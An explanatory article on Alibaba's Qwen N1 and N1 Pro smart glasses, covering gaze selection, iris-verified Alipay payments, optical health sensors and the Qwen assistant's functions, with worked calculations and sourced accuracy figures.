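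Gaze alone produced a correct selection in 53% of attempts. A selection counted as correct only if the system traced the object's outline and covered at least 90% of it. In 149 of the failures, the system found the right object but selected only part of it or included something next to it. In another 243 attempts, or 29% of the total, it chose the wrong object or the background. Small objects and clutter made selection harder, which suggests that dense menus would be difficult to use by gaze alone.

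Participants used voice corrections in 409 attempts, 239 of which ended with the right selection. In 62 of those 239, the first choice had been right, but the description had misled the participant. Counting unnoticed mistakes as failures, 594 of the 828 attempts (72%) ended correctly. The corrections were slow, with the two main processing stages together taking about 14 seconds. Newer models have since overtaken the GPT-4o models used in the study, so current glasses could be faster and more accurate. Better models would not remove errors from the eye tracker itself, which averaged 1.16 degrees after calibration.

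### Looking without asking

People look at things all day without wanting to select them. If every glance selected something, the glasses would interrupt the wearer constantly. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king in Greek myth who turned everything he touched to gold. The usual remedy is to have the wearer choose a target by looking at it, then give the command with a separate, deliberate action.

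On the Pro, a spoken question can be that action, and it also shows what kind of answer the wearer wants. Timing is still difficult, because the eyes may move on before the sentence ends. A diner might look at a dish, start to speak and glance up at the waiter. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how an earlier system, G-VOILA, handled this by favouring moments when the gaze had rested for longer and those close to the start of the question. G-VOILA recovered 89.1% of the objects relevant to the answers, but people had marked by hand where each question began and ended, which glasses in everyday use have to detect automatically.

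Wearers can control the Pro by blinking in places where speaking would be awkward. They can assign a blink shortcut to taking a photo or skipping a song. They can also blink at a museum exhibit to hear about it, or at a product in a shop to get its price.

Blinking has its own version of the Midas problem, since people blink about 15 times a minute without thinking, or roughly 7,200 times in eight hours. If the software mistook one blink in a thousand for a command, the wearer would set off about seven unwanted actions in that time. A longer blink or a double one would be easier to distinguish from an ordinary blink, but the launch reports do not specify the pattern or an error rate. Changing a song by mistake is a small nuisance, but an accidental photo may capture someone who didn't know the camera was on.

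## Iris verification for payments

The N1 Pro also uses its eye cameras to check the wearer's identity when they pay in a shop. The wearer pays with Alipay's "look to pay" function (看一下支付), which several rival brands of glasses also offer. On the Pro, the wearer's iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, must match the one on record before the payment goes through. According to eWeek, this works only in Alipay services that support iris authentication.

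### One purchase, step by step

The wearer first has to link the glasses to a payment account. The guide to GlassPay by Alipay+, Ant Group's international payment service, gives the steps for the version used in other countries. The user accepts the terms on a phone, proves their identity, records a voice sample through the glasses and sets a spending limit. The Pro needs an iris sample, either in addition to the voice sample or instead of it, presumably taken at the same stage.

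A purchase then follows the sequence that 紫牛新闻 describes. Suppose the wearer is buying a coffee for 18 yuan:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| The wearer starts the payment, for example by saying "pay 18 yuan" | Opens the payment function |
| The wearer looks at the shop's QR code | Tells Alipay whom to pay |
| The wearer checks the payment details | Gives a chance to catch a mistake |
| The wearer nods | Expresses consent |
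| The glasses check the iris | Confirms that the wearer is the account holder |
| Alipay completes the payment | Authorises the transfer |

The Pro presumably reads the details aloud. Some payment codes include the amount, but with others, such as a printed code on a counter, the customer has to supply it.

Alipay releases the money only after an iris check identifies the wearer and a nod confirms the payment. The nod is needed because the cameras can read an eye whether or not its owner wants to pay. Even after both steps, Alipay can refuse a payment, for instance if the account is short of funds.

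Alipay's developer guide to "look to pay" covers the voice version and describes some of the other safeguards. The software should check that the glasses are still linked to the account before each payment, and it cancels a payment in progress if the user takes the glasses off. If the system cannot tell whether a payment has gone through, the user has to ask the shop.

### How iris matching works

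Iris verification comes largely from the work of John Daugman, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge. Every commercial iris system in the early 2000s used his algorithms. Alibaba has not published the N1 Pro's algorithm, which may use newer methods, but any iris verification system has to turn an image of the eye into data and decide whether two sets of data are similar enough to match.

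The iris is suited to identity verification because its fine texture forms largely by chance before birth. In *How Iris Recognition Works*, Daugman (2004) compared the left and right eyes of 324 people. A person's two eyes have the same genes, but their iris patterns differed as much as those of unrelated people.

Daugman's method works as follows:

1. At enrolment, a camera photographs the eye in near-infrared light and the system stores a code made from the image. Infrared brings out the texture even in dark brown eyes, which most people in China have.
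2. At each later check, the camera takes a new image. The software finds the edges of the pupil, the iris and the eyelids, and rejects the image if less than half of the iris is visible.
3. The software stretches the ring into a standard shape, so that the size of the pupil and the distance to the camera no longer matter.
4. Filters measure the pattern of light and dark at many points and several scales. Each measurement gives two bits, for a total of 2,048. A second set of bits marks the parts that eyelashes or reflections hide.
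5. The software compares the new code with the stored one and counts the bits that differ, ignoring the hidden parts.

The result is the Hamming distance:

Hamming distance = bits that differ ÷ bits compared

If 1,600 bits are usable in both images and 160 of them differ, the distance is 0.10. In ordinary use, changes in focus, lighting and eyelid position usually alter some bits between two images of the same eye, so the system accepts any distance below a chosen threshold.

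Codes from two different eyes agree on each bit about as often as two tossed coins do, so the distance between them is close to 0.5. Neighbouring parts of an iris resemble each other, so the 2,048 bits carry only as much independent information as 249 coin tosses. In a single comparison, the chance that two different eyes disagree on fewer than a third of their bits is still only about 1 in 16 million. The software also tries several rotations of the code, in case the head was tilted, and keeps the best match, which gives a stranger's eye more chances to pass.

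智东西 reports that the Pro also combines iris features from several frames of live video and corrects for the position of both eyes, and that Qualcomm's chip protects the biometric data. Combining frames should help when the wearer blinks or one image is blurred.

### What one in a million means

Qwen developed the iris check with Ant's GPASS, a system that establishes trusted connections between smart devices and payment services. According to 吕, Qwen claims that the check wrongly accepts fewer than one in a million comparisons with the wrong person, a measure called the false acceptance rate.

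Iris recognition reached this level long ago. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, used 632,500 irises from the border-control system of the United Arab Emirates and compared every possible pair. The rate of false matches depended on the threshold:

| Hamming distance accepted | False matches between different eyes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.317 | 1 in 1 million |
| Up to 0.302 | 1 in 8 million |
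| Up to 0.282 | 1 in 284 million |
| Up to 0.262 | 1 in 200 billion |

A system could therefore let almost a third of the bits differ and still achieve roughly Qwen's stated rate. Daugman suggested an even looser threshold of about 0.33 for everyday checks of one person. The false match rate doubles with each step of 0.005 near the top of this range, so a threshold of 0.33 would give a rate of about 1 in 160,000 if the trend continues.

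Such rates are good enough for payments because the glasses perform verification, meaning they compare the wearer's iris only with the linked account holder's. If a thief puts on stolen glasses, the chance that the thief's iris passes is at most one in a million per attempt, the same as the chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN on the first try. Five attempts would raise the risk to about five in a million, and Qwen has not specified how many the glasses allow.

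Identification is much harder. Here the system does not know who the person is and searches a whole database for a match. With 100 million records and a false acceptance rate of one in a million, the expected number of wrong matches is:

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100

If a shop tried to recognise customers from their eyes alone by searching 100 million records, a false match rate of one in a million per comparison would produce about 100 wrong accounts for each customer. The chance of at least one false match in a search of *N* records is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*, where *P* is the rate for a single comparison. At one in a million, that chance reaches 63% with a million records. To keep it to one in a million for a search of 100 million records, each comparison would need a false match rate of 1 in 100 trillion. By Daugman's calculations, that requires a threshold of roughly 0.23.

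Qwen's figure is thus plausible, and a test of about 2,450 eyes could support it. Those eyes can be paired in about 3 million ways. If no pair produces a false match, the true rate is probably below one in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level, though pairs that share an eye are not fully independent. But neither Qwen nor Ant appears to have published its test's size, conditions or threshold, and no independent laboratory seems to have reported results for the Pro. 智东西 repeated the error rate given at the launch event but did not measure it.

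### What the figure leaves out

A system can easily achieve a low false acceptance rate if it often refuses the right person. The false rejection rate, the share of genuine attempts that the system refuses, is therefore just as important to the wearer, but the launch reports do not give one.

Daugman's results show why the rate at which a system accepts strangers doesn't indicate how often it will refuse its owner. With a good camera and steady conditions, two images of the same eye had an average distance of 0.019. With a poorer camera, the average rose to 0.110 and the scores varied more, while the scores for different eyes hardly changed. Poor images mainly cause refusals, so a small camera in a pair of glasses could reliably reject strangers but still refuse its owner often.

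*虹膜支付，何时才能跳出AI眼镜的演示噱头？* (胡一刀, 2026), a commentary for the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), lists reflections from prescription lenses, strong sunlight, blinking and changes in pupil size as likely causes of trouble outside the laboratory. The Pro has some advantages because its cameras stay a few centimetres from the eye and supply their own infrared light, whereas a border-control camera has to photograph a traveller standing in front of it. But each failed scan sends the wearer back to the phone, and a few in a row could put people off the feature.

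The figure also doesn't measure resistance to deliberate copies. Testers usually calculate false acceptance from other people's real eyes, but an attacker might use a high-resolution photograph, a video or a patterned contact lens. Liveness detection defends against this by checking for signs of a living eye. Biometric Update's *Ant unveils Alipay GlassPay smart glasses with iris biometric authentication* reports that Ant's earlier iris system for glasses included such checks against photos, videos and 3D masks, according to its maker. The Pro probably has similar checks, but measuring how often they stop copies would require a separate test. A good copy could also do lasting damage because a person can't replace an iris the way they would a stolen password.

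An easier option for fraudsters is to deceive the real account holder. Someone could stick their own QR code over a café's. The customer looks at it, hears the amount they expect, nods and passes the iris check, and the money goes to the wrong person. A better iris system would not prevent this. The main protection is the customer's own check of the payment details, which is weaker without a screen. The launch reports do not specify whether the glasses read out the payee's name as well as the amount, and in a noisy café the customer might miss it anyway. 胡一刀 makes the general point that checking someone's identity does not make the whole transaction secure.

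### Paying by voice on earlier glasses

Alipay's payment function came out before the Pro. *“看一下”安全支付 智能眼镜又添新功能* (江, 2025), a report in the newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), describes its launch in June 2025 on glasses from the Hangzhou company Rokid. The user said the amount, looked at the shop's code and said "confirm payment". From that phrase, the system recognised the user's voiceprint, the individual characteristics of their voice. A Rokid product manager said the glasses ignored payment commands from bystanders.

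Two days after the Rokid launch, Alipay+ (2025) announced a payment on Meizu glasses through AlipayHK, the Hong Kong version of the app. By June 2026, when Huawei added the function, Xiaomi, RayNeo and Alibaba's earlier Qwen glasses had it too, according to 新浪网's *支付宝宣布华为AI眼镜支持看一下支付 3步搞定 承诺被盗即赔* (2026). Huawei's users can confirm a payment by voice or by double-tapping a button.

In the voice version, one phrase both expresses consent and identifies the speaker. On the Pro, the nod expresses consent and the iris check identifies the wearer. The wearer can therefore confirm a payment silently, which is useful in a loud shop or a quiet library. This method may also be safer, since a fraudster can record a voice or imitate it with AI more easily than copy an iris in infrared detail. That advantage depends on the Pro's liveness detection, though, and nobody seems to have published a comparison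 of the two methods on glasses.

The time saved is less certain. Finextra's *Alipay embeds payments into AR glasses* gives Alipay's estimate that a voice payment on the Rokid glasses takes seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for a QR payment by phone. The phone figure seems high for someone already holding their phone. Glasses save the most time for people carrying bags or wearing gloves.

胡一刀 doubts that many people need iris verification, arguing that face payment struggled in Chinese shops because scanning a code was already easy, and that better accuracy would not have changed that. Iris payment spares shops the cost of new terminals, but buyers of the glasses pay for the hardware instead. A voiceprint can use the microphones already in the glasses, and a security key stored on the device needs no biometric data. These cheaper methods may well be enough for small purchases. The case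 for the iris check is stronger for larger payments, if Alipay sets a higher limit for them.

### Limits, theft and liability

Alipay does not seem to have published a spending limit for iris payments on the Pro. Its developer guide for the voice version lists an error message for payments over the limit, with an instruction to pay by phone, but does not state the limit. In the international version, users set their own daily limit. A limit of a few hundred yuan would keep the loss from a single theft small, regardless of the iris check's error rate.

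A thief may need more than the glasses to make a payment. Rokid's product manager told 江 that its glasses work only while connected to the owner's phone by Bluetooth, and that pairing them with another phone erases the link to the Alipay account. The owner can also remove the link in the Alipay app. The launch reports do not mention the same protection for the Pro, though it may well have it.

Alipay promised to compensate users for theft on both the Rokid and the Huawei glasses. The launch reports for the Pro do not repeat this promise or include the terms for iris payment, which would determine who bears the loss if the system accepts the wrong person.

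Under Alipay's (支付宝) agreement for fingerprint payment, an older biometric method, users cannot revoke an instruction confirmed by fingerprint and are solely responsible for its result. If the iris terms are similar, a customer who disputes a payment may have to explain why Alipay recorded a matching iris and a nod.

Customers who are tricked into paying may also be treated differently from those whose accounts are stolen. ZhongAn Insurance (众安保险) has a separate policy for Alipay and other payment accounts. Its terms, *网络支付账户资金损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）*, cover losses when criminals steal a password or security device, but exclude money that customers themselves transfer to someone else. The insurer could use that exclusion to reject a claim from a customer who paid a fraudster's QR code. It is unclear whether Alipay's own promise has a similar exception.

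No reports of fraud through the Pro's iris payments seem to have appeared by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the system is secure, because the glasses had been on sale for less than two months and Alibaba had not published how many people used them to pay.

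## Measuring pulse, blood oxygen and skin temperature

According to 智东西, the N1 Pro also has an optical sensor in the nose pad that measures pulse and blood oxygen, and a contactless thermometer in the bridge of the frame that measures skin temperature. The wearer can ask for a reading by voice. 雁秋 lists "what is my heart rate?" among the questions the glasses accept.

### How light measures the pulse

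The optical method is photoplethysmography (PPG), which most smartwatches also use. It works in four steps:

1. A small lamp (an LED) shines light into the skin.
2. Blood and tissue absorb some of the light and scatter the rest. A light sensor next to the lamp catches part of what comes back.
3. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small arteries, which then absorb slightly more light, so the returning light dips once per beat.
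4. Software finds the dips and measures the time between them.

Heart rate (beats per minute) = 60 ÷ average number of seconds between beats

An average gap of 0.8 seconds therefore gives 75 beats per minute.

The dips are small, often about 1% of the returning light. *Wearable Sensors as a Preoperative Assessment Tool*, a medical review, explains that the lamp and the light sensor both need to touch the skin, and that movement or a gap adds noise. A nose pad lifting by a fraction of a millimetre can change the returning light far more than a heartbeat does.

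This is a particular problem for glasses. A runner can tighten a watch strap, but glasses press on the nose mainly with their own weight, and sweat makes them slide. In September RFID世界网 listed only one frame shape for the N1 series, so people whose noses it doesn't fit well may get poorer readings.

### Blood oxygen needs two colours

Blood oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, that is loaded with oxygen. It is usually 95% or more in a healthy person at sea level. Haemoglobin absorbs much less red light and somewhat more infrared when it is carrying oxygen, so a sensor can estimate saturation by comparing absorption at two wavelengths, normally one red and one infrared.

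The software measures the size of the pulse in each colour, as a fraction of the steady light at that colour, and divides one by the other:

R = (red pulse ÷ steady red light) ÷ (infrared pulse ÷ steady infrared light)

A calibration curve, which manufacturers draw up by testing volunteers at different oxygen levels, converts R into a percentage. A common textbook approximation is:

Oxygen saturation (%) ≈ 110 − 25 × R

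If the red light varies by 0.5% with each beat and the infrared by 1.0%, R is 0.5 and the saturation is 97.5%. If movement adds another 0.5% of variation to both colours, R rises to 1.0 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, and the result falls to about 93%, even though the wearer's blood has not changed. Very strong movement causes much more variation than the pulse in both colours and pushes R towards 1, which gives 85% whatever the true value. A low reading therefore means little unless the wearer was sitting still.

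### Skin temperature

RFID世界网 describes the thermometer as infrared. This type of sensor calculates skin temperature from the amount of infrared radiation it receives from the skin.

Skin temperature differs from the temperature inside the body, which doctors use to check for fever. A cold wind can cool the skin around the nose by several degrees while the inside of the body stays at 37°C, and a hot room can warm the skin. The readings are more useful for tracking one person over many days in similar conditions than for deciding whether someone is ill today.

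### From readings to estimates

The Pro also reports several things that its sensors cannot measure directly. 송, citing eWeek, lists heart-rate variability and stress alongside the three basic readings. RFID世界网 also lists neck strain and eye health.

| What the wearer is told | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, blood oxygen, skin temperature | Sensor readings |
| Heart-rate variability | Calculated from the timing of heartbeats |
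| Stress | Estimated, probably mostly from heart-rate variability |
| Neck strain | Estimated, presumably from the tilt of the head |
| Eye fatigue | Estimated from eye movements, blinking and body readings |
| AI insight report | Written by Qwen's health model |

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. One standard measure takes the differences between consecutive gaps, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. For gaps of 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds (ms), the differences are 40, −50 and 40 ms, and the result is about 44 ms.

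This calculation needs much more accurate timing than heart rate does. If the software places the beat between the first two gaps 20 ms too late, both gaps become 820 ms. The average heart rate stays at 74 beats per minute, but the measured variability drops by a third, to 29 ms. Such an error is easy to make. *PPG Earring*, a paper on a research sensor for the earlobe, gives a sampling rate of 50 readings a second, or one every 20 ms. Software can estimate the position of a beat between two readings, but only if the signal is clean.

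Stress is measured even less directly. Heart rate variability tends to fall under stress, but also with exercise, illness, alcohol and poor sleep. According to 雷峰网, the Pro generates meditation audio when the stress reading is high, then keeps checking how well the wearer is relaxing. Sitting quietly for ten minutes would lower most people's heart rate without any audio, so a better reading would not show that the audio had worked.

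The plans for dealing with eye fatigue seem to have become simpler before the launch. LeiTech (2026), a Chinese technology site that visited Qwen's stand at a Shanghai AI conference in July, described glasses that would detect tired eyes from eye movements, blink rate and physical condition, then suggest a rest, a look into the distance or a change of posture. The October launch text, as 紫牛新闻 reported it, describes a record of eye use and help in avoiding long periods of use without a break, much of which a timer could provide.

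Only RFID世界网's September list includes neck strain. Glasses can sense head tilt, but a person's head may be at the same angle whether they lean forward with a straight neck or bend their neck over a phone.

### Qwen's health reports

Qwen's health model turns the data into what Alibaba calls an AI insight report. 智东西 reports that, with the user's permission, the model combines long-term trends in the readings with activity and exercise habits. IT之家 repeats a stronger claim, that the interpretation is "chief physician level", which refers to the highest grade of hospital doctor in China.

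A language model may well be good at explaining what a rising resting heart rate can mean, but it has to work with the data the glasses supply. A chief physician who doubted a reading would repeat it with better equipment, examine the patient and order tests. If a loose nose pad produces a week of low oxygen readings, a fluent report on them could worry the wearer more than the numbers alone. It would help if the report showed how much of the data was reliable and recommended a proper measurement before drawing conclusions. The launch reports include no sample report to show whether it does.

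### How accurate such sensors can be

Heart rate sensors are usually checked against an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signals through electrodes on the skin. Researchers have compared sensors on glasses and in the ear with an ECG, but these sensors differ from the Pro's in either method or position.

*Estimating Heart Rate from Inertial Sensors Embedded in Smart Eyewear* tested the Essilor Connected Glasses on 30 people. These glasses use a motion sensor instead of an optical pulse sensor. It can pick up the tiny head movements that each heartbeat causes. The results agreed closely with an ECG during six tasks, but the participants sat or otherwise kept still in all of them. The software scored the quality of each 22.5-second stretch of data, and stretches with higher scores had smaller errors. Withholding low-scoring readings would make the glasses right more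 often but leave gaps in the record.

Optical sensors in the ear are a closer match to the Pro's method. *Accurate detection of heart rate using in-ear photoplethysmography in a clinical setting* (Adams, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,048 hours of in-ear recordings from 97 epilepsy patients with ECG readings. After the researchers filtered out poor data, the ear sensor differed from the ECG by 0.78 beats per minute on average. This average understates the typical error, because readings that are too high and too low partly cancel out. The sensor's maker, Cosinuss, took part in the study.

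Pulse is harder to measure accurately in everyday life. In *Assessment of Physiological Signals from Photoplethysmography Sensors Compared to an Electrocardiogram Sensor*, 25 healthy volunteers wore two optical devices and an ECG for ten days. During sleep, the average error was less than one beat per minute for heart rate and 6 to 15 ms for heart-rate variability. The relative error in variability was 14% to 51% higher during activity than at rest. Stress estimates based on heart-rate variability are therefore least reliable when the wearer is moving.

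Watches give an idea of what buyers can already get. The Hong Kong Consumer Council tested smartwatches in four conditions. For 11 models from Garmin, Apple, Google, Samsung, Huawei and Amazfit, the heart-rate readings deviated as follows:

| Activity | Average deviation | Range across the 11 watches |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1.8% | 0.6–4.5% |
| Walking | 3.1% | 0.9–5.0% |
| Running | 3.6% | 1.4–9.2% |
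| Cycling | 1.1% | 0.7–1.7% |

The watches did well during cycling, probably because a rider's hands stay on the handlebars. The nine watches with a blood-oxygen result deviated by 0.9% to 2.0%.

No comparable figures seem to exist for the N1 Pro. 송 reports that eWeek found no published clinical validation of the glasses' health readings and advised against using them in place of a medical device. Neither 智东西 nor 雁秋 compared the readings with another device, and no one else seems to have published such a test by early December 2026.

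It is also unclear from the launch reports whether the Pro needs approval as a medical device in China. A product generally does if its maker intends it for diagnosis, but may not if it offers general fitness information. A phrase like "chief physician level" makes the question more pressing. The nose pad could prove as good a place to take readings as the ear or wrist, since it rests against thin skin and the head is fairly steady. For now, there is better evidence for a watch if a buyer mainly wants reliable heart-rate data.

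### A breathing prompt on a bicycle

Alibaba's main example of the sensors in use is a bicycle ride. In 紫牛新闻's account, the glasses respond to changes in the rider's heart rate by suggesting a different breathing rhythm. The company has not explained what triggers the prompt. Suppose it comes at 85% of the rider's maximum heart rate, and the software estimates that maximum with the common rule of 220 minus age. For a 40-year-old:

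(220 − 40) × 0.85 = 153 beats per minute

*In-Ear Pulse Rate Measurement* (Passler, Müller and Senner, 2019) describes a laboratory test of two optical ear sensors on 20 people who pedalled at increasing effort. Both sensors had an average error of 5% or less. If the Pro read 5% too high, the prompt would come at a true heart rate of 146, and if it read 5% too low, at 161. With an error of 1%, as in the watch tests, the prompt would come between about 151 and 155.

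Estimating maximum heart rate as 220 minus age adds another error. Many people's true maximum differs from this estimate by 10 beats per minute or more, which shifts the correct threshold by at least 8 or 9 beats. Even a perfect sensor would not correct this, but a record of the rider's past efforts could.

Larger errors are possible if the software mistakes movement for a pulse. A cyclist pedalling at 85 turns a minute pushes down 170 times a minute, once per turn with each leg. If the head nods slightly with each push, the light at the nose pad may vary at the same rate, and a rider whose heart is beating at 130 could get a reading of 170 and a needless prompt. A motion sensor can help the software subtract such rhythms. Potholes and sweat are harder to deal with, and tests on a laboratory bicycle would not show the effect of potholes.

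An unnecessary prompt would usually just annoy the rider, though a voice in the ear at a busy junction is also distracting. A missed prompt matters more if the rider has come to rely on the glasses to warn of overexertion. The advice could be poor even when the reading is correct. Heart rate rises on a hill, when the muscles need more oxygen, and a rider who deliberately slows their breathing then may feel worse.

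### Whether the N1 Pro was first

Alibaba promotes the Pro as the first AI glasses to monitor the body in real time. LeiTech reported the claim in July, and 紫牛新闻 and 雷峰网 repeated it as fact in October. *阿里千问发布新一代AI眼镜、AI耳机，AI硬件加入智能体竞争下半场* (陈, 2026) attributed it to Qwen.

Earlier glasses also measured the pulse. Meta announced its Aria Gen 2 research glasses in February 2025 with a PPG sensor in the nose pad, the same position as on the Pro. Notebookcheck describes the BlitzWolf BW-AG1, smart sunglasses that measure heart rate and blood oxygen optically and have an ultraviolet light sensor. An earlier patent, *PPG sensor and ECG sensor for smart glasses*, covers an optical sensor in the nose pad or arm.

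The claim can be true only in a narrower form. Meta made the Aria glasses for researchers, not for general sale, and the BlitzWolf pair is closer to sunglasses with sensors than to an AI assistant. So the Pro may be the first pair on general sale to combine a camera, an AI assistant and continuous body readings.

It is unclear whether "real time" means continuous measurement, because Alibaba has not published how often the Pro takes readings on its own. The PPG Earring can run for 21 hours if it measures continuously, or about 17 days if it measures for 30 seconds every ten minutes. Occasional readings are enough to follow a resting heart rate over several months, but a prompt during a bicycle ride needs continuous ones.

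## What the Qwen assistant can do through the glasses

People use the N1 and N1 Pro mostly by talking to the Qwen assistant. Alibaba wants the assistant to become a personal agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for one user across different services, but most of what the glasses do now is simpler.

### The path of a request

Alibaba has not published a full account of how a request travels, but its terms of use and several documents for developers give most of the outline. If the wearer looks at a building and asks what it is, the steps are roughly these:

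1. The wearer wakes the assistant with a spoken phrase or a touch on the frame.
2. The microphones pick up the question. The earlier Quark S1 had five microphones and a bone-conduction sensor, according to 环球网's *夸克AI眼镜发布，搭载阿里千问* (2025). Such a sensor detects the vibrations of the wearer's own voice, which helps to separate it from street noise. The launch reports do not describe the N1's microphones in this detail.
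3. The main camera takes a picture, because the question is about something in view.
4. The glasses send the sound and the picture to the phone, which passes them to Alibaba's servers.
5. Qwen models on the servers interpret the question and the picture and produce an answer.
6. The answer comes back through the phone, and the speakers in the frame play it.

Speech uses little of the wireless connection's capacity. Alipay's guide for glasses makers specifies 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, or 32 kilobytes a second, so a five-second question is 160 kilobytes before compression. A full-size photograph is several megabytes and would take many seconds to send over Bluetooth, so the glasses probably send a smaller version when the wearer only wants an answer.

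The phone also handles some tasks. According to Alibaba's terms for voice calls, when the wearer asks to call a friend, the company's servers search a copy of the phone's contacts for the name, the glasses offer the matches, and the phone makes the call. Directions come from Amap, and the terms for navigation require the phone's precise location, a network connection and Bluetooth. Both sets of terms date from April 2026 but also cover later models. The companion app also handles photo transfer, translation and the history of conversations with the assistant, according to its App Store listing.

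Without a phone nearby, the glasses can presumably still take photographs and recognise a railway station, since the chips for both are in the frame. But they probably can't look up the train or answer a question about the building.

In July, LeiTech reported that Qwen had rebuilt the voice system so that the glasses can listen while they speak. This lets the wearer interrupt a long answer, which is particularly useful without a screen because speech can't be skimmed like text. LeiTech also reported that the glasses can tell when the wearer is giving a command and when they are chatting with friends, but it gave no error rate.

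Alibaba does not appear to have published which version of Qwen the glasses use. Qwen's developer documentation lists qwen4-max and qwen3.7-plus among the models that can read images, but it covers programming tools and does not link either model to the glasses. The glasses probably use several models. A small one on the Himax chip recognises places, a health model writes the Pro's reports, and 雷峰网 says the assistant uses a customised model. Alibaba can also replace the models on its servers at any time, so the glasses may not use the same ones for long.

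### Translation, notes and looking things up

The widely reported figure of 89 languages is for the Qwen Clip earbuds. The launch reports do not say how many languages the glasses support in conversations. For meeting notes, 雷峰网 lists Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, with translation between them.

The earbuds may also suit a conversation better. Each person can wear one and speak their own language without pressing a button between turns. With the glasses, only the wearer has speakers at their ears, so the other person presumably has to hear or read the translation on the phone. Glasses with a display can show subtitles while someone is still talking, but the N1 has to play the translation over that person's voice or wait for a pause.

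Besides a transcript, the meeting function produces a summary, the main insights, notable quotations, a to-do list, a mind map and an overview by chapter, according to 雷峰网, which also reports that the software recognises technical terms from different industries. The to-do list may be the most useful of these and also the riskiest, because a task assigned to the wrong person looks no different from a correct entry, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the deadline. The wearer can also set reminders and manage a schedule by voice.

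The assistant can also name an object in front of the camera or find its price. For a dish on a menu, the software has to read the right line, but for shoes on someone's feet, it has to recognise the model and find it in a shop, presumably Taobao. If it mistakes the shoes for a similar model, it could give that model's price, and the wearer would have to check the phone to notice.

Tests of these functions are scarce. Neither 智东西 nor 虎嗅网 published accuracy figures for translation, notes, object recognition or prices after trying the glasses.

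Lai Jianhua, who runs training for Qwen in southern China, told 雷峰网 that when asked to plan five days in Guangzhou for 3,000 yuan, Qwen suggests a three-day metro pass for 50 yuan, while a general model suggests only visiting the Canton Tower and having morning tea. 雷峰网 attributes such details to Alibaba's years of shopping and travel data, but any assistant with a good web search could find the price of a metro pass. A plan based on what the traveller had enjoyed on earlier trips would be better evidence that Alibaba's data helps.

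### Food, parking and phone credit

The April 2026 update let the assistant pay for food, parking and phone credit through Taobao's instant-delivery service and Alipay. TechNode's *Qwen to unveil AI smart glasses at MWC 2026* (2026) reported in February that Qwen planned to bring food delivery and ride-hailing from its app to the glasses.

Sources differ on when food orders became available. 吕 dates them to April, but in May Alibaba Cloud still listed food delivery as coming soon, along with ride-hailing, trip planning, reviews and cinema tickets. 虎嗅网 says the April functions arrived one after another, so some wearers may have had to wait. By late October, 雷峰网 listed both food orders and ride-hailing among Qwen's functions.

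Alipay's general guide for glasses makers includes the phrases that should start each errand, but the wording on the N1 may differ.

| Errand | Example of a request | What the service still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Phone top-up | "Top up my phone with 50 yuan" | The phone number |
| Parking | "Pay the parking fee", with a number plate | The car park and the amount due |
| Coffee | "Order a Luckin coffee" | The drink, size, branch and collection time |

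Topping up a phone by voice is easy because the account already holds the phone number and the request contains the amount. Ordering a meal is much harder. If the assistant took five seconds to describe each of 20 restaurants, the wearer would listen for 100 seconds before hearing about any dishes, whereas people can glance through the same list on a phone in a few seconds. Voice ordering is therefore likely to work best for a meal the wearer has ordered before.

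The phone also remains the fallback when something goes wrong. At least four error messages in Alipay's guide direct the wearer to the phone to link the account, switch on payments, pay an amount above the limit or retry a failed payment. The N1 Pro's iris check changes how the wearer proves their identity but does not help with any of these problems.

### Answering, acting and planning

虎嗅网 argues that recognising a product or paying at a QR code is a fairly well-defined single task. A true personal agent, in its view, has to understand what the user wants, plan and carry out work across several services, and deal with anything unexpected. That gives three levels:

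- **Answering:** the assistant provides information or writes a document.
- **Carrying out one defined action:** it completes a known procedure, such as a payment.
- **Planning:** it chooses the steps, uses several services and changes the plan when a step fails.

| Function | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, object recognition, price lookup | Answering | The wearer only receives information |
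| Meeting notes | Answering | The result is a document |
| Reminders, phone calls | One defined action | The assistant saves an entry or starts a call |
| Phone top-up, parking, QR payment | One defined action | Each follows a fixed procedure |
| Food order, ride-hailing | One defined action | There are more choices, but the result is one order |
| Station reminder | One defined action | The wearer sets up the task in advance |
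| Rearranging a trip after a delay | Planning | It involves trains, taxis, a hotel and perhaps a refund |

No published test seems to show the N1 doing anything like what the last row describes. If a train is cancelled, a personal agent would have to find another, check that the hotel accepts a late arrival, reschedule the taxi and ask before spending more money. It would also have to notice if the new ticket sold out while it was making these changes.

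Planning is harder partly because errors add up. If planning a trip takes five steps and each works 95% of the time, all five work only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the assistant notices and repairs half of the failures, each step works 97.5% of the time and all five work 88% of the time. For all five to work 95% of the time, each would have to work about 99% of the time.

The closest documented example of planning on Qwen glasses comes from Qoder, Alibaba's AI programming assistant. A programmer can ask it to add a feature to a program and run the tests, then walk away while the work continues on a server. When Qoder reaches a decision the user must make, it reads out the options, and the user can reply "the second one". It speaks a short summary at the end and sends the full result to the phone. If the user asks about a photograph, Qoder first describes what it sees so the user can correct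 any mistakes before it acts.

This goes well beyond paying for parking, but it is limited to software development. Qoder wrote its guide before release, for glasses with a display that shows approvals in the lens. The version might work on the N1, since the user can do nearly everything by voice, but the guide does not mention the N1.

At the launch, Qwen vice-president Song Gang said that the same Qwen handles a request wherever it begins, understands the same person and continues towards the same goal, according to 吕. A wearer could, for example, start planning a holiday on the way to work and finish on a computer that evening.

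After trying the glasses, 虎嗅网 concluded that in some situations they still behave more like an extension of the phone than a standalone device. An assistant shared between devices can rely on the phone for its connection and still plan a trip on Alibaba's servers, so this finding is compatible with Song's claim. But the claim lacks evidence for the planning, and for the memory that would let Qwen pick up a task where the user left it. Nobody seems to have published a test of either on the N1.

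Qwen was also preparing a separate personal agent, Qwen Go!, in October. According to 雷峰网, the agent had helped a user apply for a 52-yuan refund on Taobao after a price drop. That task involved only one service, and it is unclear whether Qwen Go! works through the glasses.

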